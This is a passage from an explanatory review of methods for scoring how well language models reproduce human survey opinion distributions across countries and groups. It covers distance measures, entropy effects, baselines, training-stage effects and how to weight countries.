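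A simpler measure is the share of answers that would have to change, which Meister and colleagues used. Its usual name is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a population picks the same end of a four-point scale. A model that always picks the next option scores 0, the same as a model that always picks the opposite end, whereas the Wasserstein score is 0.67 for the nearer model and 0 for the farther one. Order should count for a question about degrees of trust, but not for one about which party people support, because the parties' numbering is arbitrary and changing it would change the Wasserstein score. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered options and the Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest, which seems the best general rule.

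| | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model and A | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| First model and B | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Even spread and A | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Even spread and B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

All three measures rank these pairs in the same order, but a score of 0.57 on one can't be compared with 0.44 on another. The choice of measure also affects scores on real data. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers to a security survey with people's, and the match was consistently higher under a Jensen-Shannon score than under one based on the chi-square statistic.

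Some studies use more than one measure. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers public opinion in Asia, reports scores from several formulas, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the formula. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distances with equal weight. This average is harder to interpret because it is neither a number of steps nor a share of answers.

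### Correlations and distances on a map

Researchers who want to know whether a model tells countries apart often use a correlation. They prompt the model to answer for each country c, take its average answer mᶜ and the people's average answer hᶜ, and calculate

r = Σ (mᶜ − m̄)(hᶜ − h̄) / √[Σ (mᶜ − m̄)² × Σ (hᶜ − h̄)²]

where m̄ and h̄ are the averages over all countries. A rank correlation applies the same formula to the countries' ranks. This kind of correlation measures steering, because a model's default answers are the same whichever country they are compared with.

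Unlike the distances above, a correlation can compare quantities measured on different scales. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, ranked countries by an index built from models' responses and compared the ranking with how favourably each country's public viewed Russia. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.59 whichever pair of statements the researchers left out of the index.

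A correlation doesn't measure how high the answers are or how far apart they lie. Suppose three countries average 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point question about God, and a model's answers for them average 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The correlation is 1, although the model's answers show almost none of the difference between the most and least religious countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries did lie close together, near the middle of almost every scale. The researchers decided that closeness to the true values wasn't enough either, so they designed a measure that also depends on how far a model's answers for a country are from the global average.

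Researchers can also calculate a correlation across questions for one population. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 play 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and answer 22 new questions. They registered the predictions before the survey took place, so the model couldn't have memorised the results. The predicted averages ranked the questions fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but some were far off. For example, the model overestimated how often people walk, predicting an average of 0.30 when the survey found 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less often.

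For the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, the usual measure is the straight-line distance between the model (m) and a country (c):

d = √[(xₘ − x꜀)² + (yₘ − y꜀)²]

where x and y are their positions on the two axes. Errors on different questions can cancel out. A model that is too accepting of abortion for a country and too proud of its nationality could land exactly on that country. The map also shows each country as a single point, which hides disagreement within it.

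Distances that combine several cultural dimensions have a similar weakness. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), Llama 3.1 came out close to Iran, India and France. A model whose answers lie between those of the three countries would probably get this result even if it didn't closely resemble any of them.

### How an empty answer can win

Averaging the Wasserstein scores for the two countries gives the first model 0.76 and the even-spread model 0.81. The even-spread model scores higher, even though it favors no answer, because its distribution is never very far from any country's.

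No model could have an average score above 0.81. The distance from a model to A plus its distance to B can't be less than the distance between A and B, just as a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. A and B are 1.15 steps apart, so the maximum is 1 − 1.15/6, or 0.81. A perfect copy of Country A also gets this score, and so does the average of the two countries' answers. The average score therefore can't distinguish a model that matches one country from one that expresses no opinion. The first model scores lower only because its answers show even more trust in the courts than Country A's do.

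The even-spread model also appears to favour one of the countries, with 0.87 against A and 0.75 against B. A reader might conclude that it had learned more from Country A's writers, when in fact A's answers are simply more evenly divided. The usual measure of how evenly answers are divided is entropy:

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Researchers usually divide entropy by its largest possible value, log₂ N, where N is the number of answer options. The result is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option is equally popular. Country A's normalized entropy is 0.92 and Country B's is 0.82.

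Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued in 2023 that this explains much of what earlier studies had found. After they averaged over different orders of the options, all 43 models gave answers closer to an even spread than to the answers of the American population or of any state. GPT-4 was the closest to people, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. Almost every model, whatever its training, seemed to match best the groups whose answers had the highest entropy.

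Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the test with selected models on the opinion surveys used by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues. Santurkar and colleagues had found that models without preference training best matched moderate, low-income, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and suggested that such people might have written more of the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that, within their categories, these groups' answers were the closest to an even spread across the options. Widowed people and those over 65, whom the models had matched poorly, gave answers that were the furthest from an even spread. Three of the larger models, all tuned to follow instructions, did not fit this pattern until the researchers adjusted for the order of the options.

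When the score uses the Wasserstein distance, it depends on where a group's answers fall on the scale as well as on their entropy. Suppose one group splits evenly between the two middle options of a four-point scale and another between the two lowest. Their answers have the same entropy, but a model that spreads its answers evenly over all four options scores 0.83 against the first group and 0.67 against the second. A model with no views will therefore also seem closer to groups whose answers centre on the middle of the scale.

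### Whether the finding holds for current models

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on current models. The closest large study, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), tested 45 models on 20 sets of survey and experimental data. Its models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now more than a year old. The researchers also asked them to predict how groups of people would answer instead of giving their default answers. Ten models were further from people's answers than an even spread would have been, so the problem remained, but the best models were clearly closer.

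Hu and colleagues also compared 13 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning improved predictions most on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as human entropy rose, disappeared at about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divisive questions. The researchers attribute this to tuned models' tendency to concentrate on a single answer. Part of the effect may come from the method, since they read letter probabilities from the untuned models but asked the tuned ones to state percentages. Still, *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) reports something similar for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, which most often failed to reproduce people's answers on the questions that divided them most.

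If current models concentrate on one answer, a group's entropy could distort the score in the opposite direction. A model that always chooses option 3 scores 0.77 against Country A, but it would score 0.93 against a country where 80 percent chose option 3 and the rest split evenly between its neighbours. The model would seem to represent the more united country better, even though option 3 is the most common answer in both. It is therefore safest to check each study for this problem by calculating how the match scores relate to the groups' entropy and how an even spread of answers would score against each group.

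### Baselines and ceilings

To interpret a match score, a reader needs to know what a model could score without any knowledge of the population and what a perfect model would score. The table gives Wasserstein scores against Country A.

| Compared with Country A | Score |
|---|---|
| Always option 1, the worst possible model | 0.37 |
| One option picked at random and always repeated (average) | 0.60 |
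| Country B's answers | 0.62 |
| Always option 3, A's most common answer | 0.77 |
| Even spread | 0.87 |
| First model | 0.95 |
| Half of a sample of 1,200 people from A against the other half (average) | 0.98 |

The worst possible score is 0.37 rather than 0, because people in Country A disagree with each other and no model can be as far as possible from all of them at once. Most real scores therefore cluster in the upper part of the scale.

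Choosing answers at random scores 0.60 and spreading percentages evenly across the answers scores 0.87, though neither requires any knowledge of human opinion. A study should compare a model that gives a single answer to each question, as at a temperature of 0, with the random score, and a model that states percentages with the even-spread score. Otherwise the study may credit a model with knowledge when it has only hedged by spreading its percentages across the answers.

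Hu and colleagues built the even spread (U) into their score for a prediction Q of people's answers P:

S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even spread scores 0. The first model gets 50 against Country A and −100 against Country B. These scores describe its performance much better than 0.95 and 0.57 do. If people's answers are evenly spread, the formula divides by zero, so Hu and colleagues divided by the average for the whole dataset instead. The best of their 45 models scored 40.8.

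The differences between groups of people give a scale for judging how far a model is from human opinion. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 of the American groups they studied matched the general public better than any of the models they tested did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change.

A stricter test is whether a model does better than a simple prediction from existing human data. For World Values Survey questions, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) used baselines including the most common answer overall and a prediction based only on the respondent's country. The researchers calculated the baselines from half of the respondents and tested them on the other half, because testing a baseline on the same answers used to calculate it would give it an unfair advantage.

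Language models don't always pass such tests. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and asked the models to fill in a questionnaire about work. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of similarity to the real data. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the profiled employees' own answers scored 0.89. In the Baltimore study, by contrast, two baselines built from the previous year's survey ranked the new questions much worse than GPT-4.1 did, with correlations of about 0.2. Language models may be most useful for new questions, where there is little human data for building a baseline.

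Comparing two random halves of a sample of people gives the highest score a model can reasonably be expected to reach. Bafna and colleagues split the 1,161 people who answered their survey in this way 1,000 times. When they ranked the questions by average answer, the two halves gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.98), so GPT-4.1's lower score of 0.71 was due to the model's own error. When they ranked the questions by how far conservatives and liberals differed, the halves correlated at only 0.35. Even a second sample of real people would have scored poorly on this measure, so GPT-4.1's 0.08 is less of a failure than it appears.

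Ceilings can be especially low for small groups. The smallest profile that Czolgowski and Iyasele mention had 15 survey respondents, and another had 350. If both groups shared Country A's opinions, a perfect model would on average score about 0.91 against the 15 and 0.98 against the 350. To avoid mistaking this noise for a poor match, Czolgowski and Iyasele counted a profile among the worst matches only when they were confident that its true distance was large.

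A study of a different task shows how a ceiling can change the interpretation of a score. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that models and people gave to passages of speeches. The total variation distance was 0.49 between a group of models and the people, 0.45 between two sets of people, and 0.75 for a randomised baseline. The models were almost as close to people as people were to one another, which is not clear from the 0.49 alone.

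### What a score of 0.86 means

Liu and colleagues reported an average Wasserstein score of 0.86 for GPT-5 across 66 countries and regions. That score puts the model's answers about 0.4 steps away from people's on a question with four options, and about 1.2 steps away on a ten-point scale. An even spread of answers across the options scores slightly higher than 0.86 against Country A, so the figure should not be read as "86 percent right".

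This doesn't show that GPT-5 had no knowledge of the countries, since Country A is invented and real populations are often less evenly divided. Finding out would require calculating the even spread's score on the same 144 questions. If that score were 0.70, GPT-5 would have closed more than half of the gap between the even spread and a perfect match, but if it were 0.85, GPT-5 would have done almost no better than the even spread. The highest possible score averaged over countries is also below 1, by an amount that depends on how much the countries disagree.

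Liu and colleagues used one helpful reference, the average of all the human distributions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.89 against Chile, one of its best results, but the human average matched Chile even better. Without that comparison, a reader might have thought that the model understood Chileans especially well.

### Average, most common answer or full spread

A population's opinion can mean its average answer, its most common answer (the mode) or its full spread of answers, and the closest model may be different for each.

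| | Average answer | Most common answer | Wasserstein score against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.90 | 3 | 1.00 |
| First model | 3.05 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Always option 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Even spread | 2.50 | none | 0.87 |

The model that always chooses option 3 is the closest of the three to Country A's average and gives the most common answer. But it never gives the answers that the other 60 percent of people chose, so it has the lowest score when the full distribution of answers is compared.

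In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a Korean shopping experiment in which people chose between three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. A baseline that always picked the most popular brand for each promotion followed the changes between promotions perfectly. Yet its Jensen-Shannon divergence from people's choices was 0.216, compared with 0.074 for a baseline that gave the brands' overall shares for every promotion. The best language model's divergence was only 0.014. For the number of packets people would buy, however, no model came as close to the full spread of answers as the overall shares did.

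The average is the right target when only the general level matters, such as when a researcher wants to know whether a country is becoming more religious or whether nearly everyone will choose the top of a scale. It is a poor target for a polarised population. If half of a country chooses option 1 and half chooses option 4, the average is 2.5, even though nobody chose option 2 or 3.

The most common answer is the right target when a model has to give one answer and should agree with as many people as possible. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares each survey respondent with the answer a model gives most often, then averages the results. This suits a study of which individuals a model agrees with, but it can't reward a model for matching the distribution of people's answers. A model that always chooses option 3 agrees with 40 percent of people in Country A, while one that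 reproduced the country's distribution exactly would agree with a random person there only 30 percent of the time.

A model can also match a group's most common view so closely that it caricatures the group. Santurkar and colleagues found that one OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single option, and that its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model seem to represent Democrats very well, even though it left out those who had doubts about him.

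The full spread is the right target when a model stands in for a survey or when minority views must not disappear. It helps to report separately how much of a mismatch comes from the average and how much from the spread. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) does this by treating both sets of answers as bell curves. For a single scale, its distance is

d² = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

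The first model's average is 0.15 higher than Country A's, and its standard deviation is 0.14 lower. About half of the squared distance therefore comes from a shift towards trust, and half from too little disagreement among the model's answers. The split is approximate because answers on a four-point scale don't form a bell curve.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 ways of simulating 85 people's answers to two psychological scales. He checked whether each reproduced the ranking of the participants, the spread of their answers and the correlation between the scales. Methods that did well on one of these often did badly on another, so researchers should decide which ones to match before they see the results.

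When the full spread of opinion is the target, a chatbot could tell every user how opinion divides. Researchers could score such a reply by comparing its percentages with the survey's. This would represent the population better than giving each user a single opinion, with each opinion appearing as often as it does in the survey. Under that approach, a tenth of the users who asked about the courts in Country A would read that the courts deserve no trust at all, and three tenths would read that they deserve a great deal.

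## How the result changes with the reference population

Researchers have tested how much a model's match score depends on the reference population, first with groups of Americans and later with dozens of countries.

### Groups within the United States

Santurkar and colleagues broke down the scores of their nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs by respondents' traits, such as political ideology and income. The table gives their Wasserstein scores for four of the OpenAI models. OpenAI had only pretrained davinci, but had also trained the other three with human feedback. The most recent was text-davinci-003.

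| | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

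Davinci matched moderates best and did about equally well with liberals and conservatives. Text-davinci-003 matched liberals best, scoring 0.038 higher with them than with conservatives, and it matched rich people better than poor people. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. They note that these groups resemble the labelers behind InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated. Hardly any of them were over 65, an age group that all nine models matched poorly. The researchers don't claim that the labelers caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated the answers for its commercial models.

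The shift is only relative, since every score in the table is lower for text-davinci-003 than for davinci. The score against very liberal Americans fell by 0.057 and the score against very conservative ones by 0.111. The newer model may be said to have "become more liberal", but it describes liberals less well than davinci did. Much of the fall is probably because the newer model puts nearly all its probability on one option. Davinci's closeness to poorer and moderate Americans may only reflect how evenly spread these groups' answers are, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

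Human feedback doesn't always have this effect. AI21's tuned model still matched the poorest Americans best, as its untuned models did. The two companies' methods may have differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show why feedback had a different effect.

The group that a model matched best also depended on the topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 topics, such as religion and guns, and calculated how often a model's best-matched group on a topic was also its best match overall. Averaged over traits such as religion and income, this share ranged from 39 to 62 percent across models. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closest to conservatives on religion, so a survey with more questions about religion could have made them look more conservative.

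### From one country to many

Durmus and colleagues found that their Anthropic model's opinions were closest to those of people in the United States and some other, mostly Western, countries. They also varied how much preference training the model received, and were surprised to find that this had no strong effect on which countries it matched. This is compatible with the American results, because Santurkar and colleagues compared models with preference training to models without it.

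Atari and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT each World Values Survey question 1,000 times. For each nation, they calculated the correlation between GPT's average answers and people's average answers across 262 variables. The correlation is high if GPT and the nation's people mostly gave high answers to the same questions.

The researchers compared these correlations with a published measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 of the 65 nations. The more distant the nation, the less its answers resembled GPT's (r = −0.70). The resemblance also rose with a nation's score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85), its income per person (0.85) and the share of its people who use the internet (0.69). The resemblance therefore seems to correlate with wealth at least as strongly as with cultural similarity to the United States.

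When Atari and colleagues grouped nations by all their answers at once, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a cluster that included Canada, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. It was farthest from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

The researchers also gave GPT a task unrelated to opinions, which was to choose the two most closely related words out of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. On 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The human data came almost entirely from visitors to a website, so they may not represent their countries well. But a developer is unlikely to have trained a model to pair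 hair with beard, so the result suggests that GPT's Western lean doesn't come only from training about which opinions are acceptable.

Studies using the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map have found similar results. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national survey data and found that all five had values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. All were in the quarter of the map that combines secular and self-expression values. Their exact positions are less reliable than the general area, because changing only the tone of a prompt can move some models a long way across the map.

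These studies used different surveys and ways of getting answers, yet they rank countries in roughly the same order. But the models they tested are now several generations old, and nearly all came from American companies.

### Country scores for recent models

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86, of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested, but scores varied widely between countries. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 when compared with the United States, 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. The gap between the United States and Egypt is about a third of a step on a four-point question, or one step on a ten-point question.

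The other models showed a similar pattern, generally matching the United States, Canada, Chile, Slovakia, Thailand and Mongolia well, and Bangladesh, Myanmar, Libya and Egypt badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the large amount of English and Spanish text on the internet explains some of this pattern. It can't explain the close match with Mongolia, since there is far less text in Mongolian than in Arabic. They speculate that models picked up Mongolian attitudes indirectly from other countries' media, but they did not test this.

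The prompt also makes the scores harder to interpret. It told the models to base their percentages on how "humans may respond", so they were estimating human opinion in general. Even a perfect estimate of world opinion would match some countries better than others, because some countries are closer to the world average.

For the United States, DeepSeek-R1 scored within 0.02 of the average of all the human distributions, which the next section discusses as a possible target. The model's high score for the United States is therefore not evidence of an American lean, because an accurate account of world opinion would have scored about as well. The lean shows up in the other countries, where DeepSeek-R1 did worse than the human average for most, particularly Egypt, Libya and Myanmar, but better for a few rich ones such as Canada.

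### Everyday norms in 90 societies

People have published a great deal about God, abortion and democracy, so a model has had many chances to learn how countries differ on them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) covers more ordinary behaviour. The human data came from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, by how appropriate they were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations.

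The models underestimated how much societies differ. For each combination, Eriksson and colleagues divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model had the size of the differences right. On average, the ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49, so the models' estimates varied less than half as much as the survey averages.

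The models were also often wrong about which societies were stricter. The correlation between their estimates and survey averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33 for the typical combination, and correcting for noise in the data raised it to at most 0.40. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. They did best on behaviours that people tended to object to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviour, which would give models more to learn from, but 15 behaviours are too few to settle this.

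The participants were not a random sample, and about 70 percent were students, so the researchers repeated part of the study with students only. The students' averages were almost the same as everyone's, and GPT-5 did hardly any better when the prompt asked about students. This makes it unlikely that the models failed because they were describing the general public while the survey mostly described students. The comparison doesn't show how a representative sample would have answered.

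After the researchers removed each model's general tendency to be too strict or too lenient about a society, its errors were smaller for more developed societies (r = −0.52 to −0.77). But the norms of developed societies were also closer to the average of the others, and their ratings varied more from one combination to another. Accounting for these two traits removed most of the relation with development, and for some models all of it. A model could therefore do well on a rich country by giving typical answers, without having learned anything particular about that country.

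### Whether models favour their developer's country

If a model's training text and annotators shape its opinions, a Chinese model might match Chinese opinion better than an American model does. Liu and colleagues' scores can be used to check this. The table compares each model's score for China with its average score for the nine other countries with full published results: Germany, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Vietnam, Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. All the prompts were in English.

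| Model | Developer's country | China | Nine other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | China | 0.827 | 0.862 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 0.795 | 0.845 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 0.817 | 0.863 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 0.824 | 0.844 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 | United States | 0.782 | 0.825 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4 | United States | 0.815 | 0.856 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.835 | 0.877 | −0.04 |

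Every model matched Chinese opinion less closely than it matched opinion in the other countries on average. The Chinese models showed no advantage in matching Chinese opinion, and GPT-5 matched it better than any of them did. One likely reason is that the models learned from similar text. Liu and colleagues suggest this because the models' answers closely resemble one another. Another likely reason is that Chinese opinion differs from opinion in most of the other countries surveyed, so any model that gives typical answers will match it poorly, regardless of who built the model.

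Czolgowski and Iyasele reached a similar conclusion with three smaller models: Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. They told each model to answer as 63 types of people, defined by country, sex, age and education, and found that no model favoured its home country. Qwen3-4B's distance from Chinese respondents was 0.436 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest for any combination of model and country. Qwen3-4B is about a third of the size of the other two models, which might explain why it did badly in general, but not why it matched Chinese respondents less closely than American or Slovak ones. The result for Bielik is less informative, because the study used Slovak respondents in place of Polish ones.

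A developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whose opinions its model will match. A government that pays for a national model hoping it will reflect the nation's values should test whether it does.

### The loss of disagreement within countries

A model can get a country's average answer right and still misrepresent its people by making them all sound alike. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this with a simple ratio:

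spread ratio = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

The ratio is 1 if the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and 0 if the model gives everyone the same answer.

Ziaei gave models descriptions of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and asked the models to predict each person's answers to six questions. Each description was about 60 words long and covered the person's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, such as how traditional or trusting they were. Five of the countries count as WEIRD: Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The others were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

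Ziaei could compare the stages of training for one family of models, which begins with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Other developers had turned that model into an assistant called Tulu 3.

| Stage | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After a last stage of reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |
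| Preference-trained model, further trained on survey answers | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap between WEIRD and other countries appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and preference training barely changed it. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that most of the change in a model's stances happens early in supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model's answers varied more than people's did in both groups of countries. A model that partly guesses will give widely varying answers for every country, so the pretrained model's equal ratios don't show that it represented Nigerians as well as Americans.

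Individual countries differ even more than the last row shows. For this model, which Ziaei trained on survey answers, the ratio was between 0.70 and 0.87 in each of the WEIRD countries. Elsewhere it ranged from 0.60 in China to 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. The ratio was 0.20 to 0.43 lower in the non-WEIRD countries for every tuned model outside the Qwen 3.5 9B family, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the Qwen family the gap was at most 0.08, so training doesn't necessarily produce a large one.

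The survey-trained model predicted 61 percent of the Nigerian answers correctly and only 53 percent of the American ones, but it reached the Nigerian figure by giving nearly all the Nigerians the same answer. Accuracy alone would have hidden this and made the model seem better at representing Nigerians than Americans. Always choosing each country's most common answer to each question would have been right 63 percent of the time over all 12 countries, without distinguishing between any two people in the same country.

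The clearest case is the question of whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. The survey-trained model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents who had been asked, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. In Kenya, the average answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10. The task was to predict what people had said, and a charity that used such a model to estimate how many Kenyans tolerate domestic violence would conclude that none do. Most people would still want a chatbot to give the models' answer when asked for its own view.

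Some loss of spread is unavoidable. Two people with the same description may give different answers, but a model that must make one best guess will give the same answer for both. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser with only these descriptions would have an average ratio of about 0.31. The WEIRD countries had ratios more than twice that, while Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were below it. The limits of the descriptions therefore don't explain why the model treated Nigerians as so much more alike than Americans.

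The temperature setting also made little difference. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 for the survey-trained model, only 3.7 percent of the model's predictions changed, and its overall ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. But the study used only six questions, with all prompts in English, so the ratios for individual countries could well change with a longer questionnaire.

### Western, or only nearest to the West

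This evidence fits two accounts. Models may resemble Western populations, especially Americans, or they may resemble no population, and Western ones just happen to be the nearest. In the first case, Americans are already well represented and a developer needs to add other people's views. In the second, Americans are badly represented too, and hiring annotators from more countries might not produce a model that resembles any of their populations.

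We can't choose between these accounts from a ranking of countries alone. For example, on the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, Durmus and colleagues' model was closer to Americans than to Russians. Its share for the economy was 40 points below the Americans', and the Americans' share was 42 points below the Russians'. So the model differed from Americans about as much as Russians did, but in the opposite direction.

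Durmus and colleagues also give an example in which Americans and Russians answered similarly. About 31 percent of people in each country said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8 percent and "depends on the situation" a probability of 67 percent. The researchers chose their examples to show how the model differed from people, so the examples may not be typical.

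Atari and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and GPT's resemblance to its people. The correlation could be just as strong if GPT were more extreme than Americans on the same issues, so, like a ranking, it doesn't show how closely GPT resembles Americans. Their word-pairing result is better evidence of a real resemblance, because GPT's choices fell within the human range, near those of several European countries.

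The same study also contains evidence that GPT had a combination of answers that no nation shared, although it resembled Western countries in the ways that nations differ most. Atari and colleagues used principal components analysis, which replaces many related variables with a few dimensions that capture as much of the variation as possible. GPT was again close to Western countries on the first two dimensions, which captured 34 percent of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth.

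Eriksson and colleagues provide the most informative results on recent models. They also asked the four models to rate the everyday behaviours without naming a society, and compared these default ratings with each model's own estimates for the 90 societies. The estimate for the United States was the closest match for three of the models and the second closest for the fourth. Typicality doesn't explain this, since between 39 and 80 other societies were closer to the average of the models' estimates. When the prompt names no society, the models' ratings seem to default to something like their estimates for the United States.

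Real Americans' survey answers were not as close to the default ratings. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 societies, depending on the model, though 4th is still quite close. The default ratings may therefore be closer to the models' portrayal of Americans than to Americans' actual views. Strictness may explain part of this gap. When a society was named, the models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. If the default ratings were also too strict, they would have seemed closer to stricter societies.

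The most direct way to test whether a model resembles a population is to compare the distance between them with the distances between groups of people. Santurkar and colleagues found that every American group in their study was closer to the American public than any model was. Those models therefore did not resemble Americans in general, even though later studies of similar models ranked Americans among the nearest populations. The models are now very old, and their answers were either unusually concentrated or unusually evenly spread, so the result may not hold today.

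The loss of spread in models' answers is also evidence against a close resemblance to any country. Even for the WEIRD countries, most of the tuned models in Ziaei's study lost some of the disagreement. A model that gives almost everyone the same answer shows more agreement than any country has. This objection is weaker for studies that ask a model for percentages, because they usually produce a wider spread.

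Models' average answers seem to lean towards those of people in rich Western countries, since this result has appeared across several surveys, methods and developers. The stronger claim, that a model's distribution of opinions resembles that of Americans or any other population, has much less support and some good evidence against it. It is therefore safer to describe a model's answers as "closest to the United States" than as "American".

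Researchers could test how closely a current model resembles its best-matching country by collecting the model's default answers and scoring pairs of countries on the same questions. If Americans scored 0.95 against Canadians and 0.85 against Egyptians, a model that scored 0.95 against Americans would resemble them as much as Canadians do. A model that scored 0.80 would resemble Americans less than Egyptians do, even if the United States were its best match.

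## Combining countries that disagree into one target

A developer that releases one model in many countries can't match all of them at once, so it has to decide how much weight to give each country. This choice can change the target a lot. In the made-up countries from the section on match scores, 30 percent of people in Country A trust the courts "not at all" or "not much", compared with 80 percent in Country B. If the two countries have equal weight, the combined figure is 55 percent. If the developer weights by population and A has five times as many people as B, the combined figure is about 38 percent, which is (5 × 30 + 80) / 6.

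| Weights | Agree with the statement | First model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 55% | 0.76 |
| A has five times B's people | 38% | 0.89 |
| B has five times A's people | 72% | 0.63 |

The model's answers are the same in every row, and nobody in either country has changed their mind.

### By country, by headcount or by use

Equal weights for countries make sense if each country is a community with its own laws and way of life. They also stop a few very large countries from outvoting all the others. Researchers often use them without comment, as Liu and colleagues did when they averaged GPT-5's scores over 66 countries and regions. But India has more than 400 times as many people as Uruguay, so with equal weights one Uruguayan would count for as much as 400 Indians. The result would also depend on where borders are drawn, which is hard to defend. If country A split into two states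 with identical opinions, the share agreeing with the statement would fall from 55 to 47 percent.

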